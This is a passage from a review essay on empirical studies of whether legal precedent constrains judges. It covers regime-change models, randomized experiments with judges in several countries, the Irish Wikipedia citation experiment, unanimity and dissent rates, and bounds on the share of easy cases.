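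Bartels's result depends on how he measured ideology. Because using vote-based scores to explain votes is partly circular, he also ran the model with scores built from newspaper editorials. With those scores, strict scrutiny was still associated with less ideological voting than intermediate scrutiny after 1972. But the change from the earlier period, which connects the result to the precedent, was no longer distinguishable from zero. Without that change, the post-1972 difference might exist only because liberals and conservatives find it easier to agree on content-based cases. Bartels reasonably responds that the editorial scores are poor for this purpose. They rank Justice Stevens, by 1994 the most liberal member of the Court on Martin-Quinn scores, as more conservative than Kennedy and O'Connor.

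Ideology scores based on justices' votes also count deference to precedent as ideology. *Courting Legal Change*, a more recent paper, tries to separate the two with a game-theoretic model that jointly estimates each justice's ideology and how much weight the justice gives to respecting precedent. It reports that precedent plays a sizable role in explaining votes, that this role varies greatly between justices and legal issues, and that including it changes some of the ideology estimates. The separation is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how justices weigh ideology against precedent.

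The Court's choice of which cases to hear can also bias the results. Bartels plausibly reasoned that after 1972 the Court would probably pick the harder content-based cases, which would make strict scrutiny look weaker than it is. But the Court also takes cases to correct lower courts. In Lamb's Chapel v. Center Moriches School District (1993), it ruled unanimously for a church that a school district had barred from showing religious films on school premises after hours. More cases like that would make strict scrutiny look stronger. Kastellec and Lax simulated this selection and found that the resulting errors of inference ranged from moderate to severe.

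### Letting the data place the break

In all these tests, the researcher picks the date of the change from the casebooks. Bartels partly addressed this limitation by also testing each of the five years before and after the 1972 rulings as the break, and his model fitted best with 1972. But he compared only those eleven dates and allowed only one break each time.

*Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes* (Pang, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) does not assume in advance when justices changed how they weighed case facts. Its model estimates the number and dates of these breaks along with the weights themselves. If a precedent matters, an estimated break should fall near its date. The results were consistent with regimes, or periods with different weights, in religion cases and in administrative law, where the proposed landmark was Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), which told judges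 to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. There was little support for the proposed regimes in free speech and police searches.

The evidence was therefore weaker for free speech, the subject of the original study, than for the religion cases that Kritzer and Richards had added as a replication. That difference may not mean that doctrine matters in religion cases but not in speech cases. As Bartels and O'Geen (2015) argued in *The Nature of Legal Change on the U.S. Supreme Court*, law can influence votes without a sudden break. Doctrine may develop gradually, or it may have a constant effect, which a comparison of two periods would miss however strong it was.

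They extended the free-speech data to earlier and later years, then examined how far apart the categories were within each period and how each category changed over time. Some results fitted an abrupt change, some a gradual one, and some stability. The earlier figures also suggest a mixture, since the Court has long favored speakers fairly steadily in cases about content-based rules, while its votes on less protected speech changed considerably.

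This account of legal development is more believable than a single break that reorganizes a whole field. It is also much harder to refute, since almost any set of votes will fit at least one of the three patterns. If justices consistently vote differently across categories, they might be following doctrine, or they might always have disliked censorship of a message more than limits on noise. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from the difference in votes unless something changes.

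### What a litigant could do with a changed weight

If the regime estimates are right, a lawyer preparing a free-speech case knows to investigate first whether the challenged rule is content-based. Bartels estimates that a speaker has a 63 percent chance of winning any one justice's vote against a content-based rule and a 41 percent chance against a content-neutral one. That is useful to the lawyer but far from enough to predict who will win.

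The lawyer also has to know which category the case belongs to, and the parties often dispute this. In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court held that a town's sign rules were content-based after a federal appeals court had treated them as content-neutral. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), it held that billboard rules were content-neutral after an appeals court had treated them as content-based. Researchers code the category from the opinions after the case is decided, but a litigant has to guess it beforehand, so the regression makes the doctrine look more useful for prediction than it is.

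If ideology carries less weight and liberals and conservatives vote more alike on content-based rules, the result depends less on who sits on the Court, so a forecast might be more likely to hold after the next appointment. The relation between ideology and votes is unstable, though. Metroka (2017), in *The Roberts Court Constitution of Freedom of Speech*, found that more conservative justices were more likely to vote for the speaker in the 2005 to 2014 terms, but found no such relation in the preceding eleven terms. A litigant who relied on the old rule of thumb that liberals favour speakers would have been misled about some of the Roberts Court's best-known cases.

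A new regime also makes older decisions a worse guide. Before Lemon in 1971, a lawyer defending public aid to a church school could cite close state supervision as a strength, but afterward it was a weakness. Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether votes became easier to predict once the new test had settled in. Compared with always guessing the more common vote, Kritzer and Richards's equation made 64 percent fewer mistakes on votes before Lemon and 33 percent fewer on votes after it. Among the seven justices who sat in both periods, however, the reduction was larger after Lemon, at 68 percent compared with 57 percent before. These figures measure how well the equation fits the votes used to build it, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

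The Lemon weights did not last either. In Kennedy v. Bremerton School District (2022), the Court said it had abandoned Lemon and instructed judges to look to historical practices and understandings. That kind of evidence had carried a lot of weight in the estimates for the years before 1971 but little in those for the years after.

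## Randomizing the law and precedents that judges read

Votes cast before and after a landmark decision come from different cases and often from different justices, so it is hard to be sure that the decision caused a change in voting. An experimenter can instead give every judge the same case and randomly assign the precedent each one reads. The groups may still differ in politics and experience, but only by chance, and a statistical test shows how large a difference in rulings chance alone would plausibly produce. The researcher does not need to score the judges' ideology or assume when the law changed.

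No court would let a researcher randomly choose which precedent governs a real dispute. Federal appeals courts assign panels roughly at random, but that varies the judges, not the law. Researchers therefore write a mock case and ask real judges to decide it. Most earlier experiments of this kind studied bias, partly because an expert judge would notice if a researcher altered the law. The experiments with precedent compare judges who read one precedent with judges who read another, not with judges who read none.

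### A war-crimes appeal before 32 federal judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, avoided the problem of expertise by using a case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose law few American judges know. At a training programme, 32 federal judges had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal on an iPad. They could open two short briefs and a statement of agreed facts, as well as a trial judgment, a statute and one precedent, each too long to read in full.

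The defendant had headed the army of a country bordering Bosnia. He had sent ammunition, fuel and salaried officers to an armed group there, knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not aimed his help at the crimes. The only question was whether the offence required help "specifically directed" at a crime. If it did, he would go free.

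Some judges received the precedent Vasiljević, which defines aiding and abetting as specifically directed acts. The others received Šainović, which holds that specific direction is not required. Neither precedent settled the matter, because the definition in Vasiljević was a dictum (a remark the court did not need for its decision), and Šainović concerned an officer who belonged to the same army as the killers and was at the scene.

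Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. In one version he was a Croat who expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was a Serb who had told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The defendant's attitude has no bearing on whether he committed the crime.

The judges upheld the conviction at nearly the same rate under both precedents: 9 of 14 with Vasiljević and 11 of 18 with Šainović, according to the study's *Online Appendix*. The rate was slightly higher with Vasiljević, even though that precedent favoured the defence. The defendant's character made a much larger difference. Thirteen of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction and seven of 17 upheld the Croat's, a gap of 45 percentage points that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had expected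 the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

### What the judges gave as their reasons

Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent in their written reasons. None gave the defendant's character as a ground. One referred in passing to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over", and that judge voted to uphold the conviction. A lawyer could not have learned from the written reasons that the defendant's character was the factor that best separated the votes.

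Eight of the 11 judges who discussed Šainović followed it, but only two of the nine who discussed Vasiljević did, and several dismissed its definition as dictum. The judges may have wanted to convict and used whatever precedent helped. A conscientious lawyer might have made the same choice, though, because the point gets more than twenty pages of argument in Šainović and one sentence in Vasiljević. If most of the judges thought on legal grounds that specific direction was unnecessary, Vasiljević would not have changed their minds and they would not have needed Šainović. This could explain why the precedent had no visible effect, but not why the Croat did so much better.

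The study had so few judges that a few mistaken votes can change the results considerably, and four of the votes are questionable. Three judges registered a vote to reverse although their reasons argued for upholding the conviction. One of them had called the Šainović analysis "heavily researched, well-reasoned, and deeply analyzed" and had presumably pressed the wrong button. A fourth wrote only that there was not enough time to form a judgment, which was counted as a vote to reverse. Correcting the three votes and dropping the fourth reduces the gap between the defendants to 37 percentage points, and an exact test gives about a 4 percent chance of such a gap arising by accident. It also makes the precedent result odder, since judges then upheld the conviction in 85 percent of cases with the pro-defence precedent and 67 percent with the other.

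### The same appeal in seven countries

Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, including 29 of the original Americans. In the six new countries they added a much stronger precedent. The mock case was based on the prosecution of the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić, whom the tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted in 2013 because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. The researchers changed the names in that ruling and presented it as an earlier decision. Its facts matched the mock case exactly, so a judge who followed it had to acquit.

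In the working-paper version, *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), 81 percent of all the judges upheld the conviction. The rate was six percentage points lower with the disguised Perišić ruling, and five points lower with Vasiljević, than with Šainović. Chance alone would fairly often produce differences this large (p = 0.16 and 0.19). Judges upheld the Serb's conviction nine points more often than the Croat's (p = 0.06).

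The judges also chose a prison sentence. The instructions for entering it used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example, and judges who saw a larger number gave longer sentences, the clearest of the three effects (p < 0.01). Those who saw 40 years imposed about three years more on average than those who saw 10.

The first study therefore probably greatly overestimated the sympathy effect. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a big gap can reach statistical significance. The Americans are among the 299, so the average gap in the other six countries must be below nine points.

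If training in precedent mattered, its effect should have been strongest in India and the United States, the two countries in the sample whose legal systems recognise stare decisis. But every Indian judge who received the Perišić ruling upheld the conviction anyway, while some who received the other precedents did not. Among all the judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the gap between Šainović and Perišić was 11 points, nearly double the overall gap, but it could still have been due to chance.

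China was the exception. The Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, analysed 48 judges from Zhejiang province. Of those who read Šainović, 86 percent upheld the conviction, as did 82 percent of those who read Vasiljević, but only four of the ten who read the disguised Perišić ruling did. The Chinese judges apparently followed the precedent, although only 14 of the 48 mentioned it. American judges had discussed the precedent they were given, but it made no visible difference to their votes.

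This is the best evidence in these experiments that a precedent can change a judge's mind, but it comes from ten people. The difference among the three precedents had a p-value of 0.02. If precedent had no effect in any of the six countries that used the strong version, there would still be about an 11 percent chance of a p-value that low in at least one of them. The Chinese judges were about a sixth of those who could have received the Perišić ruling, so their drop of about 45 points is enough to account for the whole six-point difference in the pooled data. The strongest precedent therefore seems to have had almost no effect outside China.

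### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) replaced the war-crimes appeal with an ordinary American car-accident lawsuit and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. The dispute involved choice of law (which state's law governs when an accident has connections to more than one), and a cap on damages was at stake.

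American states differ in how they decide which state's law applies to a dispute. Some use a rule, typically that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others use a standard, which tells the judge to weigh several connections and find the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Lawyers generally expect a rule to constrain judges more because it leaves them less to weigh. Klerman and Spamann randomly varied whether the judges worked under a rule or a standard, which result the law favoured, and which party was more sympathetic. They registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick the most favourable comparison afterwards.

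Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy mattered. Their 2021 working paper, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, had called the evidence about rules "stronger", so that finding weakened somewhat before publication. The working paper also reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. These judges might have misunderstood the choice-of-law question or thought the cap unfair, and we cannot tell which from their votes.

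### How large an effect each sample could detect

Failing to find an effect means little if the experiment would probably have missed a real one. By convention, a study is large enough if it has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real. The last column of the table is based on that convention, using standard approximations and the size of each group.

| Experiment | Judges | Gap from precedent or law | Gap from sympathy | Smallest precedent or law effect it would probably detect |
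|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn, United States | 32 | 3 points, the wrong way | 45 points | 45 to 50 points |
| Liu and colleagues, China | 48 | 46 points | 23 points | About 50 points |
| Spamann et al., seven countries | 299 | 6 points | 9 points | About 20 points |
| Klerman and Spamann, United States | 61 | Weak evidence of any | No evidence of any | About 35 points |

The gaps in the first three rows are between the two precedents furthest apart in direction. Nearly all the Chinese judges are also among the 299.

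With 32 judges, the first experiment had at most about a one-in-five chance of detecting a precedent that changed 20 votes in every hundred, so its null result rules out only a very large effect. The car-accident study had even less power to compare rules with standards, because it had to test whether one effect was larger than the other using four groups of about 15 judges each. It could reliably detect a difference only if the law moved votes by about 70 percentage points more under the rule than under the standard.

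Even the seven-country study would miss a true six-point effect about six times in seven. Detecting one reliably would take roughly 670 judges for each precedent. Spamann and colleagues argue that the more important finding is the upper limit on the effect, which they call small. They measure the effect as an odds ratio, the odds of upholding the conviction under Šainović divided by the odds under Perišić, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.0. An odds ratio of 4 would mean, for example, that 84 percent of judges upheld the conviction under one precedent and 57 percent under the other. A precedent that changed 27 outcomes in 100 would matter a great deal to litigants, so "small" seems the wrong word. The data do rule out lawyers' usual expectation that a precedent on identical facts will decide nearly every case.

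### Whether the precedents deserved to be followed

A defender of the legal model could reply that the judges had no duty to follow the precedents. All three were horizontal, meaning they were earlier rulings of the same appeals chamber the judges imagined sitting on. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, from the body that took over the tribunal's work, quotes the chamber's rule that when its earlier decisions conflict, it must choose which to follow, or depart from both if there are cogent reasons. The experimenters removed the conflict from the documents, but a judge who thought an earlier acquittal plainly wrong could still have declined to repeat it.

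The real chamber did much the same in December 2015, when it reversed the acquittals of two Serbian secret-police chiefs by three votes to two, partly because the trial court had required specific direction. Opinio Juris' *The Arbitrariness of ICTY Jurisprudence (Specific-Direction Style)* (2015) called the outcome completely predictable, since all three judges in the majority had already voted against the requirement in Šainović. Knowing which judges were sitting would have been more useful for predicting the appeal than reading the precedents, which conflicted.

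The same weak precedents did influence law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the original version to 91 students at elite American law schools and compared their votes with those of 31 federal judges. The students' votes depended on the law and not on sympathy, while the judges' votes depended on sympathy and not on the law. Perhaps the students were used to treating every case as an exam question, while the judges felt the seriousness of the crimes.

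Unfamiliar law is a more serious problem. Judges working with their own law know what a precedent stands for and how their colleagues read it, and they have learned over years which arguments to resist. Temple Law School's *Faculty Scholarship* describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and co-authors in which judges and lawyers worked on problems of statutory interpretation. Their answers did not vary with their cultural values, though the general public's did. Outside legal reasoning, on matters such as marijuana legalization, the same judges' opinions did vary with their values. A 50-minute introduction to war-crimes law may engage less of a judge's professional habits than a domestic statute does. The car-accident case partly answers this objection, because federal judges routinely handle such disputes and the law still had little visible effect.

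The judges were also anonymous, and no higher court would review their decisions or colleague read them. These conditions are unlike a courtroom, but they help test the strategic account of judging, which holds that judges follow precedent because others are watching. If judges followed precedent mainly out of conviction, it should have kept much of its effect in the laboratory. Its weak effect there fits the view that judges follow precedent partly to protect their reputations or avoid reversal, although the small samples and unfamiliar law could also explain it.

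We learn little from this about vertical precedent. Spamann and colleagues accept that lower courts generally follow higher ones. Their example is Obergefell v. Hodges (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Other American courts have respected the decision since, including some that had earlier ruled the other way. The researchers attribute this partly to the threat of reversal and partly to a shared understanding of what the decision means. They limit their conclusion to cases in which no precedent is squarely on point and judges choose among many loosely related ones. That description fits their weaker precedents better than the disguised Perišić ruling, which was squarely on point.

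### Wikipedia articles about Irish precedents

One experiment, *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), tested the behavior of judges in real courts. The researchers could not choose which precedents bound Irish judges, so they varied how easy some of them were to find. In early 2019 only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles. Law students, with some help from faculty, wrote articles on 154 more. The researchers had paired similar cases by year, area of law and citation record. They published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other.

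Citations to cases with a published article rose by 0.064 a month relative to the other cases, an increase of about 22 percent (p = 0.026), or one extra citation per case roughly every 16 months. Nearly all of the increase came from the High Court, a trial court with a heavy caseload that must follow the Supreme Court's decisions. Later judgments also resembled the published articles more closely in wording, even after the researchers removed the articles' quotations from the cases.

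These precedents were binding, yet a student's article affected how often judges relied on them. That makes it harder to predict a ruling by studying the law, because the outcome may depend on which relevant cases the judge happens to find. But a popular summary might make rulings easier to predict if lawyers and judges all consult it.

It is less clear that the judges themselves were reading Wikipedia. Thompson and colleagues infer it from the difference between positive citations, in which the judge followed or approved the earlier case, and negative ones, in which the judge distinguished or rejected it. Positive citations rose by 0.023 a month, while negative citations showed no measurable change. Neutral citations, 86 percent of the total, rose by 0.036 a month, but that estimate was too uncertain to tell from zero. They argue that if lawyers on both sides had been using the articles,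 negative citations should have risen too. But negative citations made up only 2 percent of the total, compared with 12 percent for positive ones, so the same proportional rise would have added only about 0.004 negative citations a month, too few to detect. The evidence that positive and negative citations responded differently is also weaker than they suggest, with a p-value of 0.07.

Thompson and colleagues counted citations and compared wording, but they did not test whether the articles changed who won. A judge may have already decided on a result and then found a convenient case to cite for it.

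## Counting agreement and estimating how many cases are easy

In the seven-country experiment, 81 percent of the judges upheld the conviction, and the precedent they had read made little difference. Judges can evidently agree for reasons other than precedent. Judges on real courts also agree a great deal, and defenders of the legal model often ask why nine justices with opposing politics would so often vote the same way if they simply voted their politics.

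### How often judges agree

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012) report in *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?* that about 30 percent of the cases the Court decided after oral argument in its 1946 to 2009 terms were unanimous. They call a decision unanimous if nobody dissented, even if some justices wrote separate opinions, as happened in 41 percent of the unanimous cases. The unanimous share rose from 21 percent in the 1946 to 1952 terms to a peak of 51 percent in 1997, and averaged 34 percent in the first five terms under Chief Justice Roberts.

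The share of unanimous decisions was 42 percent in the 2024–25 term, down from half two years earlier, according to a count by the Supreme Court scholar Adam Feldman in The Washington Times (2025). In the 2025–26 term, it was 43 percent of the first 50 decisions, with eight cases still pending, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Even if the justices divided in all eight, the share for the term would be about 37 percent. An earlier version of the report, KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026), put the share at more than half of 46 decisions. The two figures can't both be right, because more than half of 46 is at least 24 decisions, which would be 48 percent of 50.

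Judges on the courts of appeals dissent much less often. In a 2012 speech, Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, said that judges on his court agreed in 97 percent of appeals. Agreement is lower in published opinions, the ones that count as precedent. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec 2026) assembles a database of about 440,000 published decisions since 1892, and its figures imply that about 8 percent of the decisions by three-judge panels drew a dissent. The two rates are compatible because published decisions are only about 12 percent of the 2.4 million appeals in the federal records since 1971, and courts tend not to publish routine ones.

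The federal records omit nearly half of dissents. They mark about 14,000 published cases since 1971 as containing one, and Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found about 13,000 more dissents.

A dissent rate of 3 percent seems to fit what judges say about their own work. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) reports that many jurists with different philosophies agree that at least 90 percent of cases are easy, meaning that reasonable judges should not disagree about them. Economic models of litigation predict nearly the opposite, since easy disputes should settle. But easy appeals reach judges when the losing side has little to lose by appealing. Most criminal appeals fit that description because many are publicly funded.

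### Agreement without constraint

Judges are reluctant to dissent because the dissenter has to write an opinion, the majority may have to revise its own in reply, and relations between colleagues who will work together for decades may suffer. Epstein and colleagues call this reluctance dissent aversion and find it much stronger in the courts of appeals than in the Supreme Court. They also find that appeals judges conform to the majority on their court. If a more conservative judge replaces a less conservative one in a conservative majority, the majority votes more conservatively, and so does the liberal minority. The judges may therefore agree as often as before, even though the results have changed and the law has not.

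Suppose an appeals court has ten strict judges and ten lenient ones, and the two groups would disagree about every case if each judge decided alone. Cases go to panels of three, and an outvoted judge never dissents, so every decision is unanimous. Yet two randomly drawn panels hearing the same case would reach opposite results half the time. If strict judges replaced the ten lenient ones, all panels would agree, with or without precedent.

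Easterbrook thinks agreement is much better evidence of law than that. He argues that lawyers bring, and justices choose to hear, the disputes that divide whoever is on the Court, so we should expect a steady supply of five-to-four decisions even without ideological differences. The justices still decide about 40 percent of these unusually hard cases unanimously, and he thinks this is what needs explaining. His examples include Perry v. Perez (2012), a dispute over Texas election districts in which all nine justices rejected the arguments of both the Obama administration and the state.

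He is right that five-to-four decisions don't prove that justices vote their politics. But his argument also weakens the case for treating unanimity as a sign of law. He says that if liberals replaced the conservative justices, the new Court would find many of the old five-to-four cases easy and decide them nine to nothing, even though the law would be the same. He also says the rate of disagreement has been stable for more than 70 years, which is hard to reconcile with a share of unanimous decisions that more than doubled between the early 1950s and 1997.

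### Ideology in unanimous decisions

Justice Stevens dissented in 30 percent of 320 cases in the 2005 to 2009 terms, the highest rate of any justice, but he joined unanimous decisions in 39 percent. Epstein and colleagues explain such records by arguing that a mild reluctance to dissent and some commitment to legal norms are enough to produce agreement only when a case matters little to a justice's politics.

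The explanation implies that unanimity should be rarer where the ideological stakes are higher, and mostly it is. A dissent in the court below, which suggests that the case is contentious, lowered the chance of a unanimous Supreme Court decision by about seven percentage points. A conflict between appeals courts raised it by about six points, presumably because the Court takes some of these cases only to make the law uniform. Holding other factors constant, the chance of unanimity was 21 percent in civil liberties cases and 36 percent in cases about judicial power, such as who may sue. Civil rights cases are an exception, since they were unanimous 29 percent of the time, about as often as tax cases.

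Epstein and colleagues then looked at whether the unanimous decisions were conservative or liberal. If the law alone determined these outcomes, it should not matter who was on the Court. On average, 41 percent of the unanimous decisions were conservative. They estimated that replacing one of five Republican appointees with a Democratic one would lower that share by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and that going from eight Republican appointees to one would lower it by 11 to 19 points. The lower estimate in each range was not statistically significant. But when they measured ideology with newspaper editorials about the nominees, the effect was significant both in cases that resolved a conflict between lower courts and in those that did not.

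These estimates may overstate how much ideology affects the votes, because the justices also choose the cases. A conservative Court might take more cases in which a liberal lower court had made an obvious mistake, and all nine justices would then correct it. Epstein and colleagues partly dealt with this by controlling for the direction of the lower court's decision, but only in cases without a conflict between lower courts. The estimated effect was larger in the conflict cases, where they did not control for the lower court's direction, so some of the apparent effect of ideology in unanimous decisions may come from the choice of cases.

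Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022) found in *Politics from the Bench?* that ideology predicts a justice's vote better when that vote decides the outcome. No single vote decides a unanimous case, so a justice who dislikes the result gives up little by joining it. This is another reason to doubt that a nine-to-nothing vote shows how each justice would have voted alone.

Precedent seems to have some connection with unanimity. Of the 139 decisions in which the Court said it was overruling or disapproving an earlier one, 24 percent were unanimous, compared with 32 percent of the others. Epstein and colleagues had predicted a gap because they thought overriding a commitment to stare decisis takes strong ideological conviction. But by a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence is modest.

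### Using disagreement to limit the share of easy cases

Joshua Fischman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, pointed out in 2021 that neither dissent rates nor differences between Democratic and Republican appointees translate directly into a share of easy cases. His alternative needs only the premise that reasonable judges should not disagree in an easy case. If two judges would decide a case differently, then either the case is hard or one of them has made a clear error. Across many cases, this gives a limit:

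share of cases in which two judges disagree ≤ share of hard cases + first judge's clear-error rate + second judge's clear-error rate

Suppose 90 percent of cases are easy and each of two judges makes a clear error in 1 percent of all cases. The judges could disagree in all the hard cases (10 percent) and in another 2 percent because of errors. If they disagree in more than 12 percent of cases, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

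Two panels rarely decide the same case, but random assignment gives them a similar mix of cases. Suppose one panel rules for 70 percent of asylum seekers and another for 10 percent. Even if everyone who wins before the strict panel would also have won before the lenient one, the two would decide 60 of every 100 cases differently. The gap between their rates is therefore the minimum share of cases they would decide differently. This method also avoids the problem of dissent aversion, because it compares panels' decisions whether or not any judge dissents. The same calculation applies to individual judges.

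Fischman applied the method to asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, and found widespread disagreement. Either many of those appeals are hard, or the judges make many clear errors, or both. The fewer hard cases there are, the more clear errors it takes to explain the disagreement. If 90 percent of the two imaginary panels' cases were easy, hard cases could account for only 10 points of the 60-point gap between them. The panels' clear-error rates would then have to add up to at least 50 percent, or an average of 25 percent each.

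If that error rate is implausible, many more of the cases must be hard. The table shows this trade-off. Each entry is the lowest possible clear-error rate, averaged over the two panels or groups of judges being compared.

| Share of cases that are easy | Rates 60 points apart | Rates 29 points apart | Rates 12 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 9.5% | 1% |
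| 100% | 30% | 14.5% | 6% |

Either explanation gives asylum seekers in the Ninth Circuit reason to worry, because if most of the appeals are hard, the law often doesn't settle the result and the panel has to choose it, and if most are easy, panels often get them wrong.

Fischman found much less disagreement in labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit. The votes there are consistent with 90 percent of cases being easy and 1 percent of decisions being clear errors. The 29-point column in the table comes from the same court. In one of the periods Revesz studied, Democratic appointees voted against the Environmental Protection Agency 29 percentage points more often than Republican appointees when environmental groups sued. If the clear-error rate was 1 percent, at least 27 percent of those cases must have been hard. Both findings can be true if hard cases are concentrated in certain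 kinds of lawsuit or certain years. A court-wide average would then be little help to a litigant whose case falls in one of those groups.

The method gives only an upper limit on the share of easy cases. Judges who share an outlook may agree in a hard case, so the D.C. Circuit votes are also consistent with far fewer than 90 percent of cases being easy. The votes could have disproved the judges' claim and did not, but they cannot prove it.

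The gap between two panels' rates may also understate how often they disagree. In the asylum example, the minimum of 60 cases assumes that the strict panel never rules for an applicant the lenient panel would turn away. If it sometimes does, the panels disagree more often, and more of the cases must be hard or wrongly decided. Henrik Sigstad examined more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, from five settings that included the US Supreme Court and appeals courts in Norway and São Paulo. According to the Norwegian business school BI (2026), judges often departed from a consistent order of strictness. These departures mattered little for Sigstad's question, which was whether economists can safely use random assignment to judges to estimate the effects of court decisions, but for Fischman's they mean that the true share of easy cases could be well below the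 limit.

### Where a judge's party matters

Cass Sunstein and co-authors began their 2004 study of the courts of appeals by asking how much ideology affects judges' decisions when the law is unclear. Professional discipline might still keep ideology out of those decisions, or judges' attitudes might decide the hard cases. They compared the votes of judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents in published opinions across many subjects.

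Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently in many areas, including affirmative action and sex discrimination, but not in criminal appeals, federalism cases or claims that the government had taken private property. In most of the areas where they differed, judges voted more like the other party's appointees when they sat with two of them. In abortion and death penalty cases, however, judges voted much the same way whoever else was on the panel.

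Criminal appeals may show no party gap because most of them are hopeless. Cases about federalism or property also show no gap, but it is harder to believe that most of them are easy. Judges may find them hard but divide on lines that have little to do with party, or the two parties' appointees may share an outlook on them. A subject with no party gap can therefore still contain many hard cases, and a lawyer can't assume that its results will be predictable.

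Judges' behavior on mixed panels also bears on the strategic account of judging. An appeals judge who votes differently because of who else is on the panel is not simply expressing her politics or her reading of precedent. Judges probably care most about abortion and the death penalty, and in those cases they seem willing to accept the friction of dissenting. This fits Epstein and colleagues' explanation for unanimity in the Supreme Court, although appeals judges are much more reluctant to dissent.

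Later researchers have found party differences beyond these controversial subjects. ProMarket's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Affiliation on Circuit Court Decisions* (2024) argues that these differences appear in much of the courts' work. Cohen and Dehejia (2026), as summarized by Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, used about 400,000 published and unpublished cases from 1985 to 2020 and concluded that polarization emerged after 2000. If they are right, estimates from older cases may overstate how often today's judges would agree.

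Studies this large rely on machines to label decisions. In the database that Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec built, a language model's labels for whether a decision was liberal or conservative matched those of human coders about 80 percent of the time. If one label in five were wrong at random, a true gap of ten points between the parties would look like a gap of six, so where a large database shows small party differences, the real ones may be larger. But the errors may not be random. A model could mislabel unusual cases more often than routine ones, and unusual cases probably include many of the hard ones.

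### When a case feels difficult

Judges who say that 90 percent of cases are easy are presumably going by how difficult the cases felt. *Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty* (Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia, 2026) tested how reliable that feeling is in two studies, one with laypeople and one with judges. Participants voted on cases and rated how difficult they found each one. One might expect a case to feel hardest when opinion is evenly split, and equally hard to people on either side.

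People's ratings of how hard a case was depended on which side they were on. On average, members of larger majorities found the case easier, while members of smaller minorities found it harder. If nine judges in ten would affirm a conviction, the tenth will tend to find the case harder than she would if four of the ten agreed with her. A judge who is struggling with a case may therefore favor an answer that most of her colleagues would firmly reject.

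If the same is true of judges at work, a judge who finds a case unusually difficult has good reason to consult colleagues before deciding alone. Some cases she finds difficult may be easy in Fischman's sense, and in those her own vote would be the clear error.

The finding also creates a problem for legal rules that depend on whether the law is clear. American courts often excuse an official who violated someone's rights unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. A judge may sincerely find the law doubtful and excuse the official, even though nearly all her colleagues would have found it clear.

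A judge's feeling that a case is easy suggests that most colleagues would vote the same way, which helps predict their votes. But when the members of a court share an outlook, that outlook may make a case feel easy to nearly all of them even if precedent leaves the question open.

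## Comparing decision-makers who handle similar cases

Fischman could set an upper limit on the share of easy appeals because courts assign panels at random. Random assignment is more informative in asylum, disability and sentencing cases, where one official decides each case alone and may hear hundreds a year. If an office assigns cases at random, and one judge grants 70 percent of claims while a colleague grants 20 percent, differences between the claims can't explain the gap.

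The comparison is fair only if the officials work in the same place during the same period and draw cases from the same pool. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), from a nonprofit that obtains and analyses government records, cautions that judges with specialized dockets see a different mix of cases. Each official also needs enough cases to limit the effect of chance. In a sample of 100 claims, a judge who would grant half of all claims will grant between 40 and 60 about 19 times in 20.

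### What two grant rates imply

As with the appeals panels, the gap between the two rates, here 50 points, is the smallest share of cases that the judges would decide differently. The rates also set a maximum. If both judges decided the same 100 cases, the strict judge's 20 grants could all fall among the 30 cases that the lenient judge denies. They would then disagree about 90 cases and agree only on ten denials. For any two grant rates p and q,

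|p − q| ≤ share of cases decided differently ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

| Grant rates of the two judges | Fewest cases decided differently | If their decisions were unrelated | Most cases decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 62% and 29% | 33% | 55% | 91% |
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% and 5% | 0% | 9.5% | 10% |

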